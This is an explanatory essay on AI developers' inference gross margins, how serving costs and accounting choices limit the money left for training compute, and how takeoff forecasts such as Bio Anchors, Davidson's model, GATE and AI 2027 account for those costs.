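# Inference gross margins and how much AI revenue can pay for training compute

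## How AI revenue becomes a training budget

Companies that develop large AI models earn most of their revenue by charging people and businesses to use the models. Some customers pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant. Others connect their own software to the model and pay for the amount of text it reads and writes. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes time on expensive chips. The inference gross margin is the share of revenue left after the computing cost of serving customers, and only that share can go towards developing the next model.

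Investors care about that share because they want to know whether selling AI is a good business. Forecasters of AI progress also care about it, because progress has depended heavily on how much computing power developers can afford, and revenue pays for some of it. People disagree about how much revenue contributes, partly because they use the same few terms to mean different things.

### Where a dollar goes first

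An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts costs in stages. The first is cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering what the company sold. Subtracting it leaves gross profit, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. In a sample statement by staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, a business has revenue of $835,000 and direct costs of $250,000, so its gross profit is $585,000 and its gross margin is 70%. Operating expenses of $210,000 then leave an operating profit of $375,000, or 45% of revenue.

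An AI company's cost of revenue is mostly serving, which means running a trained model to answer customers' requests. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) add three more running costs: staff, sales and marketing, and legal and office expenses. They work with Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry.

Serving costs cover paying customers and, for the many chat assistants with a free version, users who occupy the same chips but pay no subscription. A company can count the cost of free users in cost of revenue with the rest of serving, or in sales and marketing, on the reasoning that the free version advertises the paid one. Sevilla and colleagues count free users when they calculate a gross margin. OpenAI also has an internal measure called the "compute margin", which Muppidi, in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its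 AI, Internal Financials Show*, defines as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. A compute margin is therefore always at least as high as a margin that also subtracts the cost of free users, and it can be much higher at a company with many of them.

Developers also sell some of their output through cloud companies, which rent out computing power and keep part of what the customer pays. Some cloud companies have a broader claim on developers' revenue. According to a staff report by the FTC, the American competition regulator, the largest of these companies retained revenue-sharing rights in their partnerships with AI developers.

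Two identical businesses can report different revenue and margins on sales made through a partner. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $10 to use a model, the cloud company keeps $3, and the developer spends $4 on serving. A developer that books the sale "gross" reports revenue of $10, costs of $7 and a margin of 30%. One that books it "net" reports revenue of $7, costs of $4 and a margin of 43%. Both have $3 left. *AI利润格局*, an article by 高 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a research note from the bank Barclays that compared two hypothetical AI laboratories, one booking such sales gross and the other net. Barclays put their adjusted gross margins 17 percentage points apart, because they sold different mixes of products, owed different shares to partners and bore different allocations of training cost. If some training cost has already been deducted from a margin,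 using that margin to calculate what is left for training counts the cost twice.

Sevilla and colleagues leave the partner's share out of cost of revenue. They grant that standard accounting would include it, but they see it as a division of profits rather than a cost of running a model. That is reasonable for judging whether models cover their costs. But an estimate of how much money the developer has left for chips has to subtract the partner's share at some point, because that money goes to the partner.

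Salaries can also be a large expense. They include the pay of the researchers who develop new models, so a company's research and development budget is bigger than its budget for research computing. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending lists research computing, other computing and staff separately where data are available.

### Why every answer costs money

Ordinary software is cheap to copy. Once a company has written a spreadsheet program, each additional customer costs it a download and perhaps a support call, and Sevilla and colleagues give 60 to 80% as the typical gross margin for software companies. An AI company also has a big upfront cost, training, but it must then do new computation for each request. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for AI services, notes that tokens, unusually for a product,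 can't be stored or resold. A company with idle chips at night therefore can't use them to produce the next morning's answers in advance.

How much work a token takes is a matter of arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, begins with the simplest case, a single chip running a model on short requests. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training has fixed) out of its memory and do about two operations with each of them. It can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

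chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) / (b × B) and (2 × N) / C

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and C is the number of operations it can do per second. The batch size, b, is the number of requests the chip handles together. It appears only in the first term because the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch but has to repeat the calculation for every request.

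An example with round numbers shows how much batch size affects cost. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each runs on a chip that reads 3 trillion bytes and does 10^15 operations per second. The chip rents for $2 an hour, the rate Erdil uses. With one request at a time, the chip spends 0.02 seconds on each token, nearly all of it waiting for memory, and a million tokens cost about $11. With 333 requests in the batch, reading and calculating take equally long, and the cost drops to about 3 cents per million tokens. A larger batch doesn't reduce the cost further, because the chip is already calculating at full speed.

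Each token has a minimum cost, and a busy service gets much closer to it than a quiet one. Real systems cost more than the minimum because they spread a large model over many chips, which lose time passing results to one another, and because a long conversation needs its own memory reads, which other requests can't share. Better chips and smaller models lower the minimum but don't remove it, so even an AI service with a million customers has to pay for the computing each new customer uses, a cost that is close to zero for spreadsheet software.

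### One stock of chips, two jobs

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for moving AI work onto devices near the user, describes training as a one-time computation that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and serving as a computation that recurs with every query. The paper criticizes companies for doing both on the same kinds of chip, but this practice lets a company choose how to divide next month's capacity between training and serving.

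*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a firm that trains a large language model and sells its output. The firm pays the same price per operation for training and serving. Training takes 6 × n × d operations, where n is the number of parameters and d is the number of tokens in the training text. Serving takes 2 × n × t, where t is the number of tokens the firm sells. Whatever the model's size, the two costs are equal when t = 3d, meaning customers have bought three times as many tokens as the training text contains. Both costs grow with n, so a developer who trains a bigger model in the hope of earning more also pays more to serve each customer.

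Chips are not perfectly interchangeable between training and serving customers. A big training run needs very fast links between chips, so spare capacity scattered across small data centres can serve customers but is of little use for the run. Some hardware suits only one of the two jobs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of Groq, whose chips are built for serving. But the same paper treats Nvidia's general-purpose chips as essential for both, and while those chips are serving customers they are unavailable for research.

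If a company spends all its revenue on computing and has no other money or costs, its margin is also the share of its chips that are free for research. With a margin of 60%, counting all its users, it spends 40% of revenue on serving them and 60% on research, so 60% of its chips are free for research.

### The budget identity

Real companies have other costs and other money, and one line can hold all of it:

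T = a × m × R + F

T is a company's spending in a year on research compute, which means all the computing it uses to develop models. R is the year's revenue and m is the inference gross margin, so m × R is gross profit. The variable a is the share of gross profit that the company spends on research compute after paying for everything else. F is outside finance for research compute from share sales, debt, suppliers or a parent company's other businesses.

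A hypothetical company has revenue of 100 units. It spends 40 on serving its paying customers and has no free users, so gross profit is 60 and m is 60%. Partners, sales, administration and salaries cost another 20. That leaves 40 of the 60, so a is two thirds. Investors put in 50. The research compute budget is then 2/3 × 0.6 × 100 + 50 = 90. Treating all revenue as money for training would give 150.

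Suppose the company now adds a free version that costs 20 to serve and brings in no new revenue. The budget falls to 70. The gross margin falls too, but only if the accountants count the 20 as a cost of revenue.

| | No free users | Free users in cost of revenue | Free users in sales and marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (R) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Gross profit | 60 | 40 | 60 |
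| Gross margin (m) | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Left for research compute | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of gross profit (a) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Outside finance (F) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Research compute (T) | 90 | 70 | 70 |

The two right-hand columns describe the same company with the same money. Either column gives the right budget, provided that m and a both come from it. Combining a margin of 60% from one column with a share of one half from the other gives a budget of 80, which is 10 too high. This mistake is easy to make when the margin comes from a press report and the other costs come from someone's estimate.

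The share a also changes with the margin. If O is the company's other costs, such as salaries and rent, and everything left over goes to research compute, then a = 1 − O / (m × R), and the identity becomes T = m × R − O + F. Suppose the margin of the company without free users falls from 60% to 40% while O stays at 20. The margin has fallen by a third, but revenue's contribution to the budget has halved, from 40 to 20, because O is fixed. The whole budget has fallen by only 22%, from 90 to 70, because investors still provide 50. If the margin were 60% but O were 80, a would be negative, because other costs would exceed gross profit by 20. Investors' money would have to cover that 20, leaving 30 for research compute.

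This accounting holds for any company by definition, but it doesn't determine whether investors would still put in 50 after the margin fell, or whether managers would cut research before they cut advertising. A forecaster has to assume a rule for those decisions, and the rules differ between forecasting models.

### Run rates, final runs and what the money buys

R in the identity is annual revenue, the amount a company earned over twelve months. AI companies more often announce run-rate revenue, which usually means the revenue of a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year. As Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out, this is not a standard accounting measure, and companies define it differently; some scale up recent bookings instead of revenue. (Augment is a marketplace for shares in private companies, so it has an interest in the subject.)

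For a company that grows slowly, calendar-year revenue and run rate nearly agree. But if a company's monthly revenue triples over the year at a steady pace and it earns 100 in total, its December run rate is about 157. Using 157 in the identity, with the margin and share from the first column of the table, gives a contribution to research compute of 63, when revenue actually contributed 40. The run rate may well be the better guide to the months ahead, but it overstates the revenue the company had to spend in the past year.

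T needs the same care, because "training" can mean two very different amounts of computing: the final training run, which produces a released model, or all research compute, which is much larger. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, divides a developer's computing into training (in several stages), evaluation, experiments, internal use of models (by coding and research agents, for instance) and deployment to outside customers. Everything except deployment to outside customers is research compute. Running a model to fix a program therefore counts as serving when a customer asks for it and as research when one of the company's own engineers does.

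Denain and Wu (2026) examined three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and found that final runs took well under half of research compute spending at each. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released. Epoch AI's estimates for final runs also exclude the "derisking runs" that developers use to prepare for them. So a gross profit several times the cost of a final run may still not cover the cost of developing the next model.

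Estimating how much training a budget can buy also requires converting dollars into operations. Denain and Wu use a formula that works in both directions. The number of operations per dollar is a chip's top speed times its utilisation (the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice) times the 3,600 seconds in an hour, divided by the hourly rent. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 25% utilisation and rented for $2 an hour, yields 4.5 × 10^17 operations per dollar. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $220 million. Denain and Wu allow for rents between $1.50 and $3.00 and, for the main stage of training, utilisation between 15% and 35%. The best combination buys nearly five times as many operations per dollar as the worst. They add that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting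 between runs, so a dollar of exploratory work probably buys fewer operations.

A takeoff model is a quantitative estimate of how fast AI will go from being partly useful to being able to do most work. In these models, computing power and research usually drive progress. The forecaster's spending assumption, the value chosen for T, determines how many operations developers in the model can buy each year, and therefore how soon more capable systems arrive.

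## The view that takeoff models can leave serving costs out

None of the best-known takeoff models includes a gross margin. Leaving it out causes an error only if the model calculates training spending from revenue. If serving customers takes 40% of revenue, for example, a forecaster who puts all the revenue into training overstates revenue's contribution by two thirds. The main modellers start instead from trends, the size of the economy or the supply of chips, and two of them subtract the computing power used for serving rather than its dollar cost.

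### Spending as a share of the economy

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", or Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, and then asked when somebody would be able and willing to buy that much. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), two later models, by Tom Davidson and by Epoch AI, used the same method to estimate the training requirement. But each has its own rule for spending.

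Cotra's rule covers spending on the most expensive single training run. As Davidson restates it in the *Takeoff speeds report*, this spending doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, and then grows by 3% a year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a summary of the report, gives that ceiling as about $200 billion. So the rule is a trend with a limit on willingness to pay. It includes no customers or prices, and it would be the same if a government paid for the run.

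Cotra doesn't specify who pays for training in Bio Anchors, so the model has no revenue estimate that could be too high. A reader can still doubt that anyone would have $200 billion for one run, especially since final runs account for a minority of research compute. Thin margins would be one reason to doubt it, but a reader can't use the model to work out how much difference they make.

Davidson's own model starts from the whole world's computing. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, the point Davidson calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Progress depends on "effective compute", which is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Part of that depends on money:

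spending on the largest training run = world spending on AI computing × share of the world's computing used for that run

Davidson guesses that the first term, world spending on computing, will double about every three years. The second term, the largest run's share of that spending, roughly triples each year after "wake up", when companies and governments grasp what advanced AI is worth. In the model, that happens once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Davidson expects that by 2030 the share will have room to grow only 10- to 100-fold before it reaches a cap. Once it does, spending on the largest run can grow no faster than world spending on computing. The rule stops applying at about 1% of world GDP, although AGI usually arrives earlier in the simulations.

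The argument for that ceiling accounts for serving indirectly, because it leaves most of the world's computing for other uses, including running AI for its users. About 60% of GDP goes to wages, and Davidson reasons in the *Takeoff speeds report* that if AI did the work of human brains, the world might pay a comparable share to rent chips to run it on. He cuts this to 10% of GDP to allow for other costs and for the possibility that AI labour would be cheaper. He also takes about a tenth of the world's annual computing as a realistic maximum for one training run, for example 30% of it for four months. A tenth of that 10% gives the ceiling of 1% of GDP.

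Davidson's model uses a guess at the overall growth of investment. In a footnote in the summary, Davidson writes that the money could come from AI companies reinvesting their product revenue or from outside investors attracted by impressive demonstrations, but adds, "I don't model either in detail."

When AI automates more work, GDP grows faster, and so does spending on the largest training run. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending growth also rises by four percentage points. But the extra money is a share of world output, most of which comes from outside AI companies, and that share is tiny compared with the revenue an AI company might reinvest. A presentation of the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, summarizes this as a loop in which better AI has more economic impact, which leads to more investment and then to better AI. The loop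 leaves out the cost of serving customers. A spreadsheet that copied the loop but replaced "economic impact" with "revenue" would therefore overstate the training budget, though Davidson's equations don't do this.

Davidson also finds that computing power for running AI is "rarely a bottleneck to automation". By the time AI can do a task, the world usually has enough chips to run the copies needed to replace the people doing it. This finding is about physical capacity and doesn't establish whether serving is profitable, since a company can have enough chips for every customer and still have no money left after paying for them.

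### Subtracting chips instead of dollars

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy under AI automation. An imaginary "social planner" decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, in chip research, in software research and in ordinary capital. The planner's aim is to make consumption as valuable as possible over time, so spending on AI is the result of an optimal choice. Two limits apply at every moment:

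computing for training + computing for running AI ≤ all the computing available

consumption + all investment ≤ world output

The first limit already subtracts serving from the computing available for training, as a critic would ask, because the planner can't train models with computing that is running AI workers. Training also affects how much computing it takes to run AI. In *GATE*, AI can do a task somewhat beyond its training by computing for longer. If the task calls for ten times as much training as the largest run has had, running the AI takes between 10 and 100 times the minimum computing for that task, depending on how well extra running time substitutes for training. A larger training run removes this penalty. The planner may therefore train more so that serving takes less computing later, and a forecast with one fixed margin can't represent that choice.

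The second limit is looser than a company's budget, because the planner can use any of the world's output to buy chips, whereas an AI company can use only what it earns and what it can raise from others. *GATE* also has no prices, so it can't be used to calculate a margin. *GATE* lists the lack of competing firms as a significant limitation and warns that the planner may get the pace of AI progress wrong. It has an optional setting in which the planner undervalues research because some of the benefits go to other people. A thin margin would have a similar effect on an investor, who would collect only a small part of what AI was worth to its users. But whoever runs the model has to choose the size of that effect, because it isn't calculated from sales or serving costs.

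AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, relies partly on the projections of computing power in Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean uses the capacity of the factories that make and package chips to project that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. Dean also projects that the leading company's share of that stock will rise from about 5% to about 20% over three years, so its computing power will grow about 3.4-fold a year.

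Dean then divides the company's computing among its uses. Serving customers takes 33% in 2024, 28% in 2026 and 13% by the last quarter of 2027, as the company shifts more of its chips to automated research. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. Because the shares add up to 100%, the computing left for other uses already excludes serving.

Revenue affects the forecast only through Dean's judgement about who will get the chips, as no formula converts sales into training spending. In the forecast, Anthropic starts with slightly less compute than OpenAI because its lower revenue and smaller user base give it less access to capital. Meta's share falls because the revenue from its models lags.

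Dean also projects the leading company's revenue and total computing cost. Together with the division of its computing, these figures imply an inference gross margin, which is not given in the forecast. Serving cost is the share of computing used to serve customers multiplied by the total computing cost. The 2027 share in the table below is the average of the quarterly shares, weighted by quarterly spending.

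| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4bn | $14bn | $45bn | $140bn |
| Total computing cost | $6bn | $16bn | $40bn | $100bn |
| Share of computing that serves customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Implied serving cost | $2bn | $4.8bn | $11.2bn | $17bn |
| Implied inference gross margin, free users included | 50% | 66% | 75% | 88% |

A second series of computing costs in the same forecast gives margins of 55%, 73%, 81% and 86%. The margin rises steeply in both cases because the company earns 35 times as much in 2027 as in 2024, while its serving cost rises only about eight- or elevenfold, depending on the series. So the AI 2027 forecast subtracts serving costs but relies on an optimistic assumption about them. If serving took half of revenue in 2026 instead of a quarter, it would use $22.5 billion of the $40 billion of computing. The company would then have to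 do less research than Dean projects or find outside money for more chips.

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model eight months after publishing AI 2027. It models the automation of AI research, first of coding and then of the judgement used to choose experiments. The forecaster has to project the path of computing power separately and supply it as an input. Serving costs could make that projection too high, but the equations that use it don't treat revenue as funding for training. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is a trend forecast with a similar structure. It extends past growth in training, inference and investment separately and examines what might interrupt each trend.

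### Which forecasts overstate the budget

None of the five main models assumes that all AI revenue can pay for training, but some prevent other forms of that error better than others.

| Model | What sets the amount of training | Where the cost of running AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's Bio Anchors | A spending trend, up to 1% of US GDP | Nowhere |
| Davidson | World spending on computing × share for the largest run, up to about 1% of world GDP | In the computing left over from the largest run |
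| *GATE* | A planner's best use of world output | In the limit on total computing |
| Dean | Chip production × the company's share of chips | In the company's division of its chips |
| AI Futures Project | A projection of computing power made outside the model | In that projection, if the forecaster allows for it |

Leaving out serving costs overstates training growth in a simpler forecast, which assumes that as AI companies' revenue grows, they spend the full increase on training. People make this calculation informally when they compare a company's revenue run rate with the price of its next training run. The omission doesn't affect forecasts that extrapolate AI revenue to estimate when AI will do most of the economy's work, because they use revenue as a sign of what AI can do and don't model how it is spent.

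A model can tie training to revenue and still account correctly for serving costs. In Hao and Merrill's model, described in the first section, a profit-maximising firm chooses how large an AI model to train by weighing expected sales against the costs of training and serving. However, their model explains one firm's decision and does not project AI progress over time. A takeoff modeller who wanted to replace Davidson's guess about investment with figures from a company's accounts would need to subtract serving costs from revenue in every year of the forecast.

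### Why modellers leave the margin out

One defence is specific to Davidson's model. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that after "wake up", the amount of computing in the world will depend on how fast companies can design and make chips, because buyers will be willing to pay for all of them. Davidson therefore treats "dollars spent on computing" as roughly a count of chips and ignores changes in their price. If every developer had less gross profit, they would all bid less for chips, but the factories might still sell just as many.

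This argument holds for the total supply of chips as long as buyers still want every chip at a price that covers the cost of making it. It doesn't settle who gets the chips or what they do with them, and scarcity makes the division between serving and training more important. A developer can also get around the limit on total supply for a while by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and expected that OpenAI and Anthropic might increase their shares rapidly for a few years. It thought that further scaling after that would require "an economic transformation". Before that point, a developer has to outbid other users of chips with money from gross profit or investors.

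Another defence of this view is that investors pay for training before the revenue arrives, so this year's margin needn't limit this year's budget. In Dean's figures, the leading company spends more on computing than it takes in as revenue in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Outside finance, F in the identity from the first section, makes up the difference. If F is large and doesn't depend on the margin, a modeller can get the budget about right without knowing what serving costs.

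But F probably does depend on the margin that investors expect. They invest in the hope of sharing later profits, and a company that will never earn much on each sale has less to offer them. Outside finance lets a developer spend before it has the gross profit, which can matter a great deal in a forecast that covers only three or four years. Over a longer period, the expected margin still affects spending because it affects how much investors will put in. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons computing might depart from its trend.

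Modellers can also point out that a constant margin changes the level of spending but not its growth rate. Suppose revenue starts at 100 and triples every year, and all gross profit goes to research compute. The research budget also triples every year, from 60 to 180 to 540 at a 60% margin and from 30 to 90 to 270 at a 30% margin. A forecaster who starts from companies' actual training spending and extends it at the growth rate of revenue doesn't need to know the margin, because the starting figure already reflects it.

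Something similar is true of research in the standard equation that *GATE* uses for progress in software:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is the efficiency of the software, I is investment in research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. When φ is positive, progress gets harder as software improves. If investment grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ × g / φ, which doesn't depend on the level of investment. A country or company that always invests half as much ends up with less efficient software, but that software improves at the same rate.

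The argument depends on three conditions: the margin must be constant, developers must spend a constant share of gross profit on research compute, and revenue must grow for reasons unconnected with the training budget. As the first section showed, fixed costs such as salaries can change the share of gross profit spent on research compute.

That last condition is the hardest for a takeoff model to meet. Suppose a company spends all its gross profit on training, and each dollar spent adds a dollar to its annual revenue the next year. With revenue of 100 and a gross margin of 60%, it spends 60 and has revenue of 160 the next year. With a margin of 30%, it has revenue of 130, so halving the margin halves the growth rate. The loop in Davidson's presentation, from better AI to more investment and back to better AI, has this form if the investment comes from AI revenue. The level of spending also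 matters when AI speeds up its own development, because a developer that takes longer to build the first useful research systems gets their help later. So the defence is sound for a trend line but fails for a closed loop between revenue and training. Real companies are probably somewhere in between, since their sales also depend on factors such as customers' habits and research done elsewhere.

The remaining argument for leaving serving costs out is that uncertainty about margins is small next to the other uncertainties. Davidson estimates that training AGI takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, but considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The simulated time between the two milestones runs from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 years at the 90th. Raising the margin from 30% to 75% multiplies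 the revenue left after serving costs by only 2.5. The spending path is also rough. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes its growth figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", so an explicit margin would make the path look more precise than it is.

This is a convincing reason to work on the compute gap first, but a less convincing reason to leave out a cost when we know which way the omission biases the forecast. The compute gap could turn out to make takeoff faster or slower than the central estimate, and Davidson's range includes both possibilities. Counting serving costs as money for training can only make the training budget too large, and widening the range around a forecast doesn't correct an error that is always in the same direction.

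The comparison also depends on healthy margins. A fall from 75% to 30% divides gross profit by 2.5, but a fall from 75% to 5% divides it by 15. At a zero margin, revenue contributes nothing to training.

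## The view that serving costs leave too little for training

Other people doubt that revenue is any guide to what an AI company can spend on training. They point out that usage grows with revenue, and serving costs grow with usage. The company also has to serve free users. Customers tend to move to the newest model, which is often the most expensive to run. A better model then replaces it within months, perhaps before it has earned back its development cost.

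Growing use, free users and expensive new models affect the inference gross margin, while the short life of a model affects overall profit, which is what remains after the company also pays for research, salaries and sales. A company can keep 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving its customers and still lose money overall, so evidence of a healthy margin doesn't refute a claim about overall profit.

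Ed Zitron, a public relations consultant who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, has made both kinds of claim. In a September 2025 passage quoted in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, he wrote that the average user costs a generative AI company far more in computing than the company earns from that user. If that were true, the margin would be negative, and gaining customers would increase the company's losses.

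### Costs that grow with revenue

Serving costs rise with use because every answer takes chip time. Zitron predicts in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that costs will rise linearly with revenue "in perpetuity".

Some of Zitron's evidence came from documents about OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reports that OpenAI spent $3.8 billion on inference there in 2024 and $8.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The documents also listed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under an agreement to share 20% of its revenue. Zitron used those payments to estimate that OpenAI's revenue was at least $2.5 billion and $4.3 billion for the same periods. On these figures, OpenAI spent about $2 on inference for every dollar of revenue in 2025.

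The revenue estimates were much too low. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports audited 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion for OpenAI and a cost of revenue well below that. Zitron had called a total of $13 billion very unlikely only two months earlier, as Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* points out. The Azure figures may still be accurate, because they could include the cost of running models for free users and for OpenAI's own research. If so, they don't measure the cost of serving paying customers.

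Zitron's argument about run rates is stronger. *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026) describes how the press reported annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI in September 2026 and a corrected figure of $50 billion in October. The larger figure included gross sales through cloud partners, which OpenAI normally counts net. A forecaster who started from the first report would have overstated revenue by 40% before subtracting any costs.

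If serving costs rise in line with revenue, gross profit can too, so rising costs alone don't leave too little for training. The argument holds only if serving costs more than a dollar for each dollar of sales, or takes a growing share of it, and there are examples of both. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the coding startup Cursor had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026. Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* reports that OpenAI's margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, when the company had forecast 46%. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that 13-point miss meant $1.7 billion less gross profit. OpenAI's audited accounts, which classify costs differently, show its margin rising. Anthropic expected to miss its own 2025 target by 10 points, although its margin had improved from −94% to about 40%.

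OpenAI's more recent numbers look better. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts OpenAI's inference cost at $8.4 billion in 2025 and a projected $14.1 billion in 2026, an increase of 68%. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $12.4 billion, nearly as much as in the whole of 2025. If costs stay close to the projection, serving will take a smaller share of revenue in 2026 than in 2025.

Growth can also take chips away from research directly. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* describes an "inference trap" in which a good model attracts a surge of users, and the company must limit their use, raise prices or borrow capacity from its researchers. In March 2025, when a new image feature brought ChatGPT a million users in an hour, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had borrowed computing capacity from its research division. A positive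 margin can't relieve such a shortage immediately, because getting more chips takes time, but if the new users pay, their gross profit can later rent more capacity.

### Free users

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users in 2025 and about $4 billion serving free users, according to press figures that Sevilla and colleagues cite. On revenue of $13.1 billion, its margin was about 66% counting only the cost of paying users and 35% counting free users too. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) gives a lower estimate of $2.9 billion for serving 910 million free users. The total is large because there are so many free users, each of whom costs OpenAI only about $3 to $4.50 a year.

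A company can spend less on free users by giving them a smaller model or tighter limits, and it can offset the cost by showing them advertisements. OpenAI has projected advertising revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and up to $15 in 2030. Revenue of $2 would cover about half the cost of serving a free user, and $15 would make free users profitable unless serving them became much more expensive. Advertising had reached an annualized $1 billion by August 2026, or about $1 per free user, so most of this revenue is still only projected.

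The same reply applies to sales and marketing, which reduces overall profit but not the gross margin. Managers can cut advertising without reducing the computing power that serves users, but they may not be able to cut it by much. PitchBook puts OpenAI's annual loss of subscribers at 41%, and the company has to replace them, often with users who started on the free version. Even established software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce spend 27% to 35% of revenue on sales and marketing.

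### New models and flat subscriptions

Newer models often "reason" before they answer, producing many tokens that the user may never read. If a new model costs half as much per token to serve but uses five times as many tokens, each answer costs 2.5 times as much. The margin depends on whether the customer pays for the extra tokens.

FutureSearch, a research company, predicted that inference margins would stay above 50% through 2025. It later concluded that the average margin across all models had stayed above that level, but only because customers shifted towards cheaper, older models and because of deals with large companies. Margins on the most advanced models had not improved as it expected. This supports the worry about expensive new models, but the shift towards older ones counts against the idea that all customers move to the newest models.

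Subscribers, unlike customers who pay by the token, don't pay more when a model uses more tokens. Zitron considers subscriptions one of the industry's biggest mistakes. Zitron's *Why Are We Still Doing This?* gives the example of someone with a $20 monthly Claude subscription who uses computing that would sell for $163. If Anthropic's gross margin is 38%, as The Information reported, serving that person costs $101. Zitron thinks prices would have to rise by at least 300% to fix this, and that most consumers would then leave.

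People often compare AI companies to Uber, which lost money for years and then raised its prices. Zitron objects that Uber charged for each ride, so its customers didn't have to change their habits when rides became more expensive. AI subscribers who switched to paying by the token would face unpredictable bills, because nobody knows beforehand how many tokens a task will take.

But the $163 customer is a heavy user, and a subscription business can lose money on heavy users and still profit if enough others use little. Zitron also cites Anthropic's documentation, which gives an average cost of $6 per developer per day for its coding product, but he dismisses that as unrealistic for anyone who codes seriously. Over 21 working days, $6 a day comes to $126 at list prices, or $78 in serving costs at the same 38% margin. Anthropic would lose money on that developer at $20 a month and make money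 at $100. The example supports usage limits and more expensive plans, which both companies already have, but it doesn't show that subscriptions lose money on average.

### Whether GPT-5 earned back its cost

Sevilla and colleagues tested much of this argument on OpenAI's business from 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, to 11 December, when it released GPT-5.2. They included all of OpenAI's products because they had no figures for revenue and costs by model. The table compares their rounded figures with the more exact ones in their notes.

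| | Rounded | More exact | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn | $6.1bn | Steady growth from about $1bn a month in July to $1.7bn in December |
| Serving compute, free users included | $4bn | $4.3bn | A share of the year's serving cost in proportion to revenue, plus $0.2bn for other computing |
| Staff | $1bn | $1.2bn | 40% of all pay, with the rest assigned to research and development |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
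| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2bn | $0.2bn | 1.6 to 2 times 2024 spending |

Gross profit was therefore about $2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues put the gross margin at 30%, with a 90% range of 25% to 45%. After staff, sales and administration, their central estimate of the operating margin is −5%, with a range of −30% to 10%. The central estimate is a small loss because the more exact costs add up to $6.2 billion, although the rounded ones add up to less than revenue. The operating margin excludes all research and development and Microsoft's 20% share of revenue, which would take another $1.2 billion.

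In the budget identity from the first section, this puts *a*, the share of gross profit that goes to research compute, at about zero. OpenAI had $6 billion of revenue, and its other costs used up the gross profit before it paid for any research. About $1 billion of the staff cost was stock rather than cash. If that is excluded, OpenAI had about $0.9 billion in cash from these sales, but Microsoft's share was larger than that, so outside finance must have paid for essentially all of the research compute.

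Early copies of the article give a gross margin of 48%, which implies serving costs of about $3.2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues revised the article on 6 March 2026 after new information led them to raise their estimate of serving costs. They now start from a reported margin of 33% for the whole of 2025, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on serving that year. They also removed the cost of serving free users from sales and marketing. OpenAI reportedly spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, compared with $300 million in all of 2024, and they concluded that only the 2025 figure included that cost. The old margin implies a gross profit of $2.9 billion for the period, over 60% more than the revised figures imply.

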